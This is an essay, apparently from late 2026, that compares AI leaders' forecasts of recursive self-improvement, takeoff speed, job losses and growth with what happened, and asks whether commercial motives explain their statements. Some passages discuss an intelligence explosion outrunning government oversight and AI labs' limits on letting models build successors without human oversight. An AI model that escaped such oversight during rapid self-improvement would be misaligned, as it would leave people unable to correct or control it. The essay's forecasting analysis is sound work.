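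Cotra's third step can support either side. Because research gets harder, keeping the pace at two for a year is already an achievement that requires AI to become steadily more helpful, but progress would fall back if AI's help stopped growing. Amdahl's law also limits the acceleration. As AI speeds up coding and experiments, researchers spend more of their time on work it can't do, so further improvements in its coding matter less and less. This limit isn't permanent, because p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, can grow. If AI learns to choose good experiments, that work moves from the slow part of the formula to the fast part, and the overall speed-up can rise suddenly.

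In January 2026, before most of these figures existed, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) concluded that the available evidence was not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an explosion would be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The new data give a much clearer picture of what has happened, but they are still poor evidence for telling the start of an explosion from a one-off increase.

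### A year of advances in a few weeks

On 28 September 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Pachocki of OpenAI, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper that includes a more extreme scenario, in which AI makes a year's worth of advances in weeks (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). The researchers estimated that once AI can do research and development as well as an expert, a developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

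Making a year's progress in four weeks would be a 13-fold speed-up, more than six times METR's estimate for Anthropic. By the rule of thumb that Kwa used, researchers would have to work about 100 times as fast to achieve it on the same chips. Having millions of researchers would help less than it sounds, because they would all be waiting for the same computers and, as Cotra points out, a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done per hour as one person.

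The authors listed several things that could prevent the explosion: too little computing power, parts of the work that prove hard to automate, diminishing returns, and long training runs. The last is another example of Amdahl's law. If a year's progress includes a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, AI can at best compress the year into three months, a fourfold speed-up. To compress it into four weeks, AI would also have to train models faster or learn enough from smaller runs.

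The authors presented a year of progress in weeks as a scenario, so a sceptical co-author could sign the paper without expecting that to happen. Pachocki's signature is still informative because the paper includes a warning that the speed of progress might increase many times over. Three weeks earlier, he had written in his own essay only that the current speed could be sustained into recursive self-improvement.

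The authors wanted governments to be able to see how far companies had automated their research, and to slow or pause it. They proposed mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. They wanted these in place beforehand, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". A government that received a company's figures once a quarter could miss a four-week explosion.

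## How fast have leaders said jobs and the economy will change, and what has happened?

The effect of faster AI research on jobs and incomes depends on how quickly employers adopt the resulting models. Several leaders have forecast that employers would adopt them very fast.

### The forecasts

Amodei made the best-known forecast on 28 May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also said he could imagine an economy that grew 10% a year while a fifth of people had no work. In January 2026 he repeated the forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs at Davos, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026).

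Amodei's emphasis then shifted twice in two months, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Whether jobs are lost depends on demand. If lawyers can each draft ten times as many contracts and clients want ten times as many, nobody loses a job, but if clients want only twice as many, law firms need a fifth of the lawyers.

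Suleyman was more definite, telling the Financial Times in February 2026 that most tasks of people who work at a computer "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That puts his deadline between February and August 2027. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. In the same interview he predicted "human-level performance" on most professional tasks, which is a much weaker claim, because employers may still give people tasks that an AI can do. His December forecast, for 2027 or 2028, kept only the weaker claim.

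Of the leaders, Altman has most openly changed his mind. He once said that AI would "probably replace most of the jobs people do today" (Schneid, *Sam Altman Says AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ He Once Predicted Probably Won’t Happen*, 2026). In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that a sizeable OpenAI division would be 85% run by AI within "some small single-digit number of years" (Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). In March 2026 he said that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, 2026). But in May he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*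 (2026) also reports his view that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

That August he made the same admission about business in general. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him as saying he had thought software companies would be "up for grabs right away" after GPT-4 came out in 2023. Instead, people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same way. "We've all been too ambitious on timelines", he said, though The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* notes that he didn't give new ones.

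Hassabis has been more hopeful about the long run. In June 2025 he predicted an era of "radical abundance" if everything went well and said that new tools generally lead to new jobs, according to Fortune (2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports that by February 2026 he was describing a turbulent transition of about a decade before that era. At Davos he had said that entry-level jobs and internships could suffer that year and that he was already noticing this at DeepMind. He had also said that nobody knew what would happen to work after AGI.

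### Nadella's 10% test

Nadella proposed a test instead of a forecast. In February 2025 he dismissed companies' announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and told Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Later that year he applied the figure to the developed world, GeekWire reports, and said 10% might have been the peak rate of the Industrial Revolution. (Economic historians usually put Britain's growth in that period at 3% a year or less, so his test is stricter than he suggested.)

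At 2% growth an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 10% in about 7. By the time the slower economy has doubled, the faster one is 28 times its original size. The test is appealing because a change that large would be obvious, and no company could produce it with an announcement. Like Christiano's yardstick, though, it depends on how far AI has spread through the economy as well as on what AI can do. Growth can also rise before AI makes anybody more productive, because building a new data centre adds to national output. World output grows by only about 3% a year, so the test is a long way from being met.

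### Why fast AI can mean slow economic change

Amodei explained that delay most fully in February 2026, when he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the models' capability is one fast exponential and their diffusion through the economy is another that follows it. He called diffusion "fast, but not infinitely fast" and summed up his view as a "soft takeoff", with smooth but fairly steep exponentials.

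Adopting AI takes time and money. Programmers and start-ups can start using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, almost at once. At a large company, lawyers must approve it, the security team must check it, and executives must justify the expense and explain the plan to the managers below them. Amodei said big firms were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but still many months later than start-ups. A lack of trust also slows adoption. Altman told Cowen that people may want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better.

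Regulation adds a further delay in some industries, above all in medicine, where it limits even Amodei's hoped-for tenfold speed-up of biology.

Firms must also invest in new ways of working before they gain much from a new tool. Nadella described how a multinational company made forecasts before it had computers on every desk: faxes went round, somebody turned them into a memo, and other people filled in the numbers. A firm that bought spreadsheets but kept the memos would have gained little. He thinks this kind of "change management" is the real obstacle for AI. Altman puts some of the blame on AI companies. He compares current products to the smartphones of about 2003, which had most of the iPhone's technology but not the idea that made people change their habits.

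Finally, the tasks that AI can't do limit how much automating the others can raise output, as Amdahl's law describes. The Miami Herald mentions a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found AI could already do the work of 11.7% of the US labour market. If every employer handed over all of that work at no cost, and the people it freed moved into the remaining jobs, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.117), a rise of about 13%. Spread over ten years, this would add little more than one percentage point a year to growth. An economy that grows at 10% a year for a decade ends up 2.1 times as large as one that grows at 2%. By the same formula, AI would have to take over 53% of all work to make that difference, and much work is physical.

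Patel thinks people use diffusion as an excuse for AI that isn't good enough. He argued that hiring a person is slow and risky, yet companies do it all the time and pay workers more than $50 trillion a year. An AI can read a company's files in minutes, and an employer who likes one copy can have a thousand more. If firms aren't replacing staff with AI, the most likely reason is that it can't yet do the whole job. Patel still employs people to pick the best clips from his interviews because models do a "seven-out-of-ten job" and don't improve with feedback as an employee would.

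Amodei agreed that AGI had not arrived, and said that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. He claimed that even AI of that kind would take time to spread. He had a 50/50 hunch that it would exist within one to three years, and thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in another one or two years, or possibly five.

Amodei was also acting on that uncertainty. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. But he would not buy enough computing power to support that much revenue. The company has to order it a year or two ahead, and if it ordered enough for $1 trillion and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A chief executive who expected the economy to change immediately would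 have ordered more, so his purchases are good evidence that he takes the delay seriously.

### Are the jobs disappearing?

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. The government also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation may explain the weak hiring. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment still fell to 4%, which can happen when people stop looking for work.

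Unemployment of 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work in the US, which has a labour force of about 170 million. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* ("Altman admits error, Amodei changes his tune", July 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had been eliminating a net 16,000 jobs a month. At that rate, it would take more than 50 years to put 10 million people out of work. To do so by May 2030, when Amodei's five years run out, AI would have to eliminate about 250,000 jobs a month from now on, some 15 times as many. The article also cites Goldman Sachs research which found that building data centres for AI had created 200,000 jobs since 2022, though construction jobs are temporary.

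The best evidence on Amodei's side concerns jobs that were never created. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, compared white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. They found about 31.9 million jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend would have given. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote the two groups' explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. This would also explain why employers attribute few layoffs to AI. The Miami Herald reports that employers cited AI for nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, less than 4% of the shortfall.

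If Amodei were right, one would expect to see a hiring freeze first, since firms usually find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss somebody. But the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. White-collar employment has also been falling since April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had done much with it. Burning Glass and RAISE US themselves caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

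Their figures for entry-level jobs are more informative because they compare industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. The difference is real but small compared with a forecast that half of such jobs could disappear. The industries that use the most AI may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, which could explain some of the difference.

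Figures for the technology industry seem to conflict. The Miami Herald cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that big technology companies hire nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. Wallstreetcn cites Goldman Sachs data showing that the number of entry-level employees at leading technology companies grew by 12%. Both can be true if hiring has recovered a little from a very low level, but together they don't show that hiring is still collapsing.

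Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, made a similar comparison between occupations in July 2026 and found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. Interest rates affect both groups, so they are less likely to distort this comparison than to distort a national total. He argued that AI's abilities are too uneven to replace whole jobs, since there is no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handles every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

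McCrory's result is consistent with the Burning Glass estimate, because unemployment by occupation can miss a hiring freeze. A graduate who never gets a first job in accounting isn't counted as an unemployed accountant. McCrory noted that hiring of young people had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI. He also allowed that AI that automated innovation could eventually produce something like the singularity in standard economic models.

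Data on individual firms are more encouraging but harder to interpret. The payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs followed nearly 22,000 American businesses, and those that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2%, according to Wallstreetcn. AI may have helped these firms grow, but it is just as plausible that growing firms have more money to spend on AI, or that these firms took customers from rivals that were cutting jobs.

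In *Workforce in motion*, a report from McKinsey's research institute, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move out of declining occupations over the next decade. That is close to the number who would lose their jobs if unemployment rose to 10%, but these workers would have ten years to find other work. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, though only about one in seven of the affected workers could move with little or no retraining.

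### How much are people and firms using AI?

Almost 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot. This is rapid growth for a new technology, but the figure doesn't measure how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts the same as a programmer who runs ten agents.

Spending is a better guide to how much businesses use AI. Ramp and Revelio Labs put a business in their top group of AI users if it spent more than $30 a month per employee, Wallstreetcn reports. By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using 20 times that amount of AI every day. If $30 a month counts as heavy use, most firms can hardly have begun to hand their office work to AI.

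This is compatible with Anthropic's revenue growing tenfold a year. From such a low base, spending on AI can multiply many times before it approaches what firms pay in wages.

### What happened to software

Programming is the best place to look for large effects, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers were early users. In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was. People said they were starting a lot of projects with Claude Code, but he couldn't see a wave of new products and features. Amodei agreed that this was a reason to think change wouldn't be instant, though he still expected it to be very fast.

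This is partly because somebody also has to decide what to build, review it, test it and persuade people to use it. If coding is a third of the work behind a product and AI makes it three times as fast, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 29%. Amodei guessed at the time that coding models sped up the work of AI companies by 15% to 20% in total, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Amodei also said that AI writing 90% of the code and firms needing 90% fewer engineers are "worlds apart". He expects demand for engineers to fall that far eventually, but only after AI has taken over nearly everything else they do.

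Jim Farley, chief executive of the carmaker Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace almost half of America's white-collar workers. Ford has since hired several hundred more engineers because it needs people with deep expertise to check the quality of its automated tools, according to Wallstreetcn. Ford already had the tools, so slow purchasing can't explain why it needed more people. This is only one company, but its experience supports Patel's suspicion that AI can't yet do the whole job.

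### Which forecasts have failed?

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: rapid disruption of software companies after GPT-4 | Soon after March 2023 | Failed, as he admits |
| Hassabis: entry-level jobs and internships could suffer | 2026 | Broadly right about hiring, but the cause is uncertain |
| Suleyman: AI fully automates most office tasks | February to August 2027 | Not yet due, and far off course |
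| McCrory: AI doesn't noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | On course |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Wrong at the early end, otherwise open |
| Altman: AI does 85% of the running of an OpenAI division | Before about 2035 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis: radical abundance after a turbulent decade | Mid-2030s | Not yet due |
| Nadella: growth of 10% as the sign of AGI | No date | Not met |

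Suleyman's forecast looks least likely to come true as he worded it. Employers would have to hand over most of their office work to AI within about eight months, and neither their spending on AI nor their employment figures suggest that they are about to. If he meant only that AI would be able to do the tasks, he may be roughly right, but most office workers could still have their jobs when that happens.

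Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. He said what AI "could" do and gave no probability, so low unemployment in 2030 would not strictly refute him. The early part of his range was too early, because unemployment was near 4% a year after he spoke. The later part depends on whether AI goes from doing parts of jobs to doing whole ones. If it does, job losses could come quite suddenly, because people can stay employed as long as a few of their tasks still need a person. Unemployment might then stay low for most of the period and rise only near the end. Altman made the same reservation about his own reversal in May, when he said of the risk to jobs that "it still may" happen.

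## How have the dated predictions fared, and are the leaders consistent?

Forecasts about what AI can do should be easier to check than forecasts about jobs, which also depend on interest rates and hiring plans. Whether a forecast came true still depends heavily on its wording. In the table below, each forecast is judged by its original wording, so one that came true late counts as missed.

| Speaker | Made in | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
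|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2011 | An "impressive proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Missed: no single system had all four |
| Legg | 2011, renewed in 2025 | Human-level AI by 2028 on average, now a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" | 2028 | Open |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of the next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
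| John Schulman | May 2024 | Models able to carry out whole coding projects in one or two years | May 2026 | Met |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open, but Amodei has since allowed for 2028 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | June 2025 | Agents that do "real cognitive work" in 2025 | 2025 | True, but already true when he wrote it |
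| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that "figure out novel insights", likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman | June 2025 | Robots that do real-world tasks, which "may" arrive in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by a loose definition |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Open, though Musk says it has arrived |

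Altman's forecast of novel insights was risky, and AI's new results in mathematics bear it out. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* took him to mean "fresh understanding", not just processing existing knowledge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also meets that standard. A mathematician guided the work for months, but Altman hadn't said the systems would work alone. His forecast about robots is much safer, since a robot vacuum cleaner already does a task in the real world. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz called the milestones a bold prediction, "modulo the 'may'" in Altman's wording.

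Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who left the company in August 2024, made his forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast earlier that year. Anthropic reports that in early 2025 its best model could do tasks that take people an hour and a half, and a year later it could do 12-hour tasks. By May 2026 Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, though another copy of Claude judged the results. So Schulman was right, at the later end of his range. He also guessed that AI would replace him in his own job in about five years, a prediction that isn't due until 2029.

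Musk's predicted dates have slipped, but by less time than has passed. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports his April 2024 guess. A month later, when a Google product manager asked how long until AGI, Musk replied "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that by late 2025 he was saying it might come in 2026. Between April 2024 and January 2026, his date moved back one year while 21 months passed, so his predicted wait fell from about 20 months to 11.

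Anthropic's predicted date for powerful AI is the next to arrive. AI has met one part of Amodei's definition by proving unsolved theorems. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, which is hard to reconcile with a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works alone for weeks.

### The forecast about 90% of code

At a public Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of "all the code produced", which is the natural reading.

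He was forecasting a huge jump. By October 2024, AI was generating just over a quarter of new code at Google, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier on 80 million GitHub contributions and found a similar share among Americans writing in Python. The best industry figures for later dates are in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) and *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), both from DX, a company that surveys developers about how much of their code AI writes. For Anthropic, the figure nearest the deadline is an outside estimate in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, and the latest is from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

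| Period | Code counted | Share AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Python functions by US contributors on GitHub | 30% |
| About October 2025 | Lines merged at Anthropic | Roughly 50% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Code at several hundred organisations | 22% |
| First quarter of 2026 | The same survey | 27% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | The same survey | 52% |
| May 2026 | Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% |
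| September 2026 | "Contributions" to Anthropic's code | Over 90% |

The measures differ too much to form a single trend, but none was close to 90% at the 10 September 2025 deadline. That month, The Information asked Claude to assess the prediction by the chief executive of Anthropic, Claude's developer, and Claude began its answer with "Grade: F".

About a month after the deadline, Amodei told Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research thinks even that was overstated, because only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every throwaway script might have brought the total close to 90%. The following June, Anthropic confirmed in a footnote that its leaders' figure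 of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

The later figure is stronger but vague. Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code was used without human changes. Taken at face value, the figure means Anthropic needed at most 18 months to reach a level Amodei had expected in three to six months. The rest of the industry was only about halfway to that level in spring 2026.

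Redwood Research interprets Amodei as giving his prediction a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. A sceptic who gave failure a 70% chance would have assigned twice as much probability to the actual outcome. That is weak evidence against a forecaster, and people who never make checkable predictions never face even that. The refusal to admit the miss matters more, because Anthropic asks the public to trust its warnings about more dangerous abilities that outsiders can't check.

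### Too fast or too slow?

Six of the predictions in the first table have been settled, not counting Altman's remark about agents, and three were right. The other three, by Legg, Musk and Amodei, gave dates that were too early. None of the six came true long before its date.

The three predictions that came true were easier to meet. A forecast that some system will produce a novel insight needs only one example, while AI can write 90% of the code only if most programmers change how they work. Better coding models appeared in November and December 2025, yet AI's share of the code in DX's survey rose by only five percentage points the next quarter. DX suspects that most teams hadn't yet adapted to the new models. Amodei's miss was therefore partly about adoption, which Altman has admitted he also expected too early. OpenAI's success with its intern also counts for less than an outsider's would,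 because the company chose the target, did the work and judged the result.

There are recent signs that leaders have also underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In May 2026 Jack Clark thought AI had shown little originality, and six months later it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hassabis and Altman both decided during the year that AI was progressing faster than they had expected. On balance, leaders have predicted widespread adoption and broadly human-level AI too early, and have lately predicted advances in mathematics and research somewhat too late.

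Nearly all of these predictions are timelines, so they hardly test the leaders' views on takeoff speed.

### One company, several audiences

In 2026 Anthropic addressed the public, governments and investors within a few months, and it used the phrase "closing the loop" in two senses. In June the phrase referred to a future stage, dated "20XX?", in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. In October Anthropic told investors that it was already closing the loop, by which it meant that each version of Claude helps build the next by running experiments, preparing training data and reviewing code. According to Montoro, Anthropic said this process made its models cheaper to train and run, and presented it as one of the largest structural advantages in the business.

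In five months the meaning of the phrase had changed from full recursive self-improvement to the weak kind. The two documents don't contradict each other on the facts, but an investor who read the June essay could easily think Anthropic was much further along than it was.

The tone changed as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". The company also said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to close the loop. Yet the amended prospectus of 2 November contained some blunt warnings. Anthropic said its data on the pace of progress arrived late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). It didn't expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations safely without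 meaningful human oversight. It also warned that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for accelerated progress, based on models it expected to have rather than its current ones.

Anthropic then did more than it had told investors to expect. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only under an industry-wide arrangement. About five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day waiting period, neither of which depended on anyone else.

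An earlier mismatch was between the dates Amodei gave an audience and those Anthropic gave the US government. At the March 2025 event, Amodei said with 70% to 80% confidence that he expected AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in "two years, three years, maybe four", or between March 2027 and March 2029. That same month, Anthropic advised the government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This was at or before the start of Amodei's range, and it didn't include his 20% to 30% chance of being wrong.

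Altman's statements differ mostly in mood. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called the prospect of a faster takeoff stressful. In July, he said of the singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life" (quoted in Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). These feelings are compatible, but he expressed only one of them to each audience.

### Words that changed their meaning

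By autumn 2026, the leaders were using "AGI" in two different senses. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, while Hassabis's test for it was whether an AI could rediscover relativity from the physics of 1900. Legg doubted that OpenAI's newest model met even the company's own definition. If OpenAI counts today's models as AGI anyway, Altman was right in 2024 that AGI would matter less than people thought, but only because the standard for AGI has been lowered.

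The word "singularity" has never had a precise meaning. Altman and the expert who disputed his claim in July used it differently, and Quiroz-Gutierrez used it in a third sense, to mean AI that surpasses human beings.

Anthropic's June essay reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, but Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu and OpenAI have since used it in the weak sense. The most useful response has been to replace the yes-or-no question of whether it is happening with a number. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic will regularly publish the share of its research that Claude leads. These figures will show whether the share rises, even if people disagree about what 26% means.

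### Who changed their mind, and why

The leaders gave evidence for some of their revisions. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he cited the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face attack. Pachocki published a series of test scores with his suggestion that an avalanche of advances was conceivable in 2027. Altman dropped his forecast about office jobs because those jobs still existed.

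Others are harder to assess. Hassabis moved his AGI forecast from the end of the decade to two or three years away, saying that his date kept getting closer. Altman said takeoff would be faster than he had thought, without giving the old figure or the new one. Musk replaced one missed year with the next. Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI slipped from 2026 to 2027 between his two long essays, without comment from him. In late 2025 Redwood Research had worried that Anthropic would be late to admit a mistake about its early 2027 date, or wouldn't admit it at all.

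The table shows how the companies' views on takeoff speed have changed. OpenAI set out its view in 2023, but the other companies said less then about what would follow AGI, so their rows start later.

| Company | Earlier view | View in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: hopes for a slow takeoff, with a fast final stage | Takeoff faster than Altman first thought | Faster |
| Anthropic | 2024: AI helps build better AI, with diminishing returns | Progress "drastically faster" since the summer, because of AI | Faster |
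| Google DeepMind | 2025: change perhaps ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution | AGI in two to three years, but no measured speed-up by October | Nearer date, no clear change in speed |
| xAI | 2024: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Three to five years from there to AI smarter than all of humanity | Later date, speed stated for the first time |
| Meta | 2025: self-improvement "slow for now" | No newer figure | Unknown |
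| Microsoft | 2025: self-improvement, within limits | Steady exponential growth | None |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have clearly raised their estimates of takeoff speed itself. Both also reported the heaviest use of AI in their own research in 2026, so their leaders may have seen the change first. But Google DeepMind also used AI heavily and measured no acceleration.

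## Do commercial motives explain what leaders say?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies whose leaders have clearly raised their estimates of takeoff speed, and investors expected both to go public soon. Some critics conclude that the talk of speed is a sales pitch, or a way to get rules that hurt rivals. Leaders who promise a gentle transition are suspected of wanting to keep the public calm, though they may simply believe what they say.

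| Suspected motive | What leaders would say | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to investors and recruits | Progress is fast, and our company is ahead | Volunteering bad news, or delaying products at real cost |
| Steering regulation against rivals | AI is dangerous enough to need rules that we already meet | Asking for rules that bind their own company most |
| Calming the public | Change will feel gradual and most jobs are safe | Forecasts of mass unemployment or loss of control |
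| Sincere belief | Much the same thing to every audience, even before there was money in it | Changing the message with the audience, or refusing to act on it |

Predicting a fast takeoff can raise a company's valuation, because it implies that future products will be worth far more than present ones, but it can also lead to regulation that blocks those products. Predicting a slow takeoff reassures legislators but makes a trillion-dollar valuation harder to justify. Since a critic can find a financial interest behind either prediction, the interest alone proves little. The timing of a statement, its audience and any harm it did to the speaker's interests are more informative.

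### Statements made near share sales

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for an initial public offering (IPO). Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of trying to stir up hype. A Miami Herald columnist had already noticed Anthropic expanding access to its most powerful model a day after the filing, and wrote that the "safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the result "marketing gold". Similarly, OpenAI announced its targets for an AI research intern and a full AI researcher on 28 October 2025, the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money.

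But these companies make big statements and big financial moves so often that many will coincide by chance. Suppose a company has six financial events a year and a critic counts any statement made within two weeks before or after one as suspicious. Those windows cover up to 24 weeks of the year, so nearly half of statements made at random times could look suspicious.

Anthropic also wrote in the June report that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. A company writing only to sell would have left this caveat out, so it is some evidence of good faith, though including it did Anthropic little harm. Nolan's article repeated the eightfold figure without the caveat.

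The State of AI makes a broader argument against the theory that such warnings are marketing. Before the IPO, Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly warned about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement. No underwriter wants such headlines in the weeks before a roadshow, when a company presents its shares to investors, and companies usually spend money to suppress them. A lab that recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes employ someone who says so at a bad time. This is a good explanation for one employee's warning but a weaker one for an essay that the chief executive planned.

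### When a delay raises the share price

Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price of $83 the week before Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, then rose after the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports a rise of roughly 7% at the opening. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives a rise of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading.

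The Reuters figures imply a previous close of about $91.50, so the shares had already recovered by more than 10% from their low before the essay appeared. An 8% move was therefore unremarkable for this stock. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have affected the price. The company had sold its IPO shares at $83 eleven days earlier, so the rise brought it no extra money from that sale, although it benefited existing shareholders.

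The price is more useful as evidence of what the delay cost. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. If a six-week delay pushed all of that growth back six weeks, revenue would afterwards run about 16% below its previous path. Investors who expected such a loss would probably have sold. Those who didn't sell may have thought the delay would barely affect sales, or that better security was worth the wait. Either way, the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears.

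Anthropic made other changes that are harder to dismiss. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Skilled researchers are scarce, so Anthropic gave up something valuable by reassigning them. But Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to act, because it depends on recruiting people worried about AI and has to keep their trust. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

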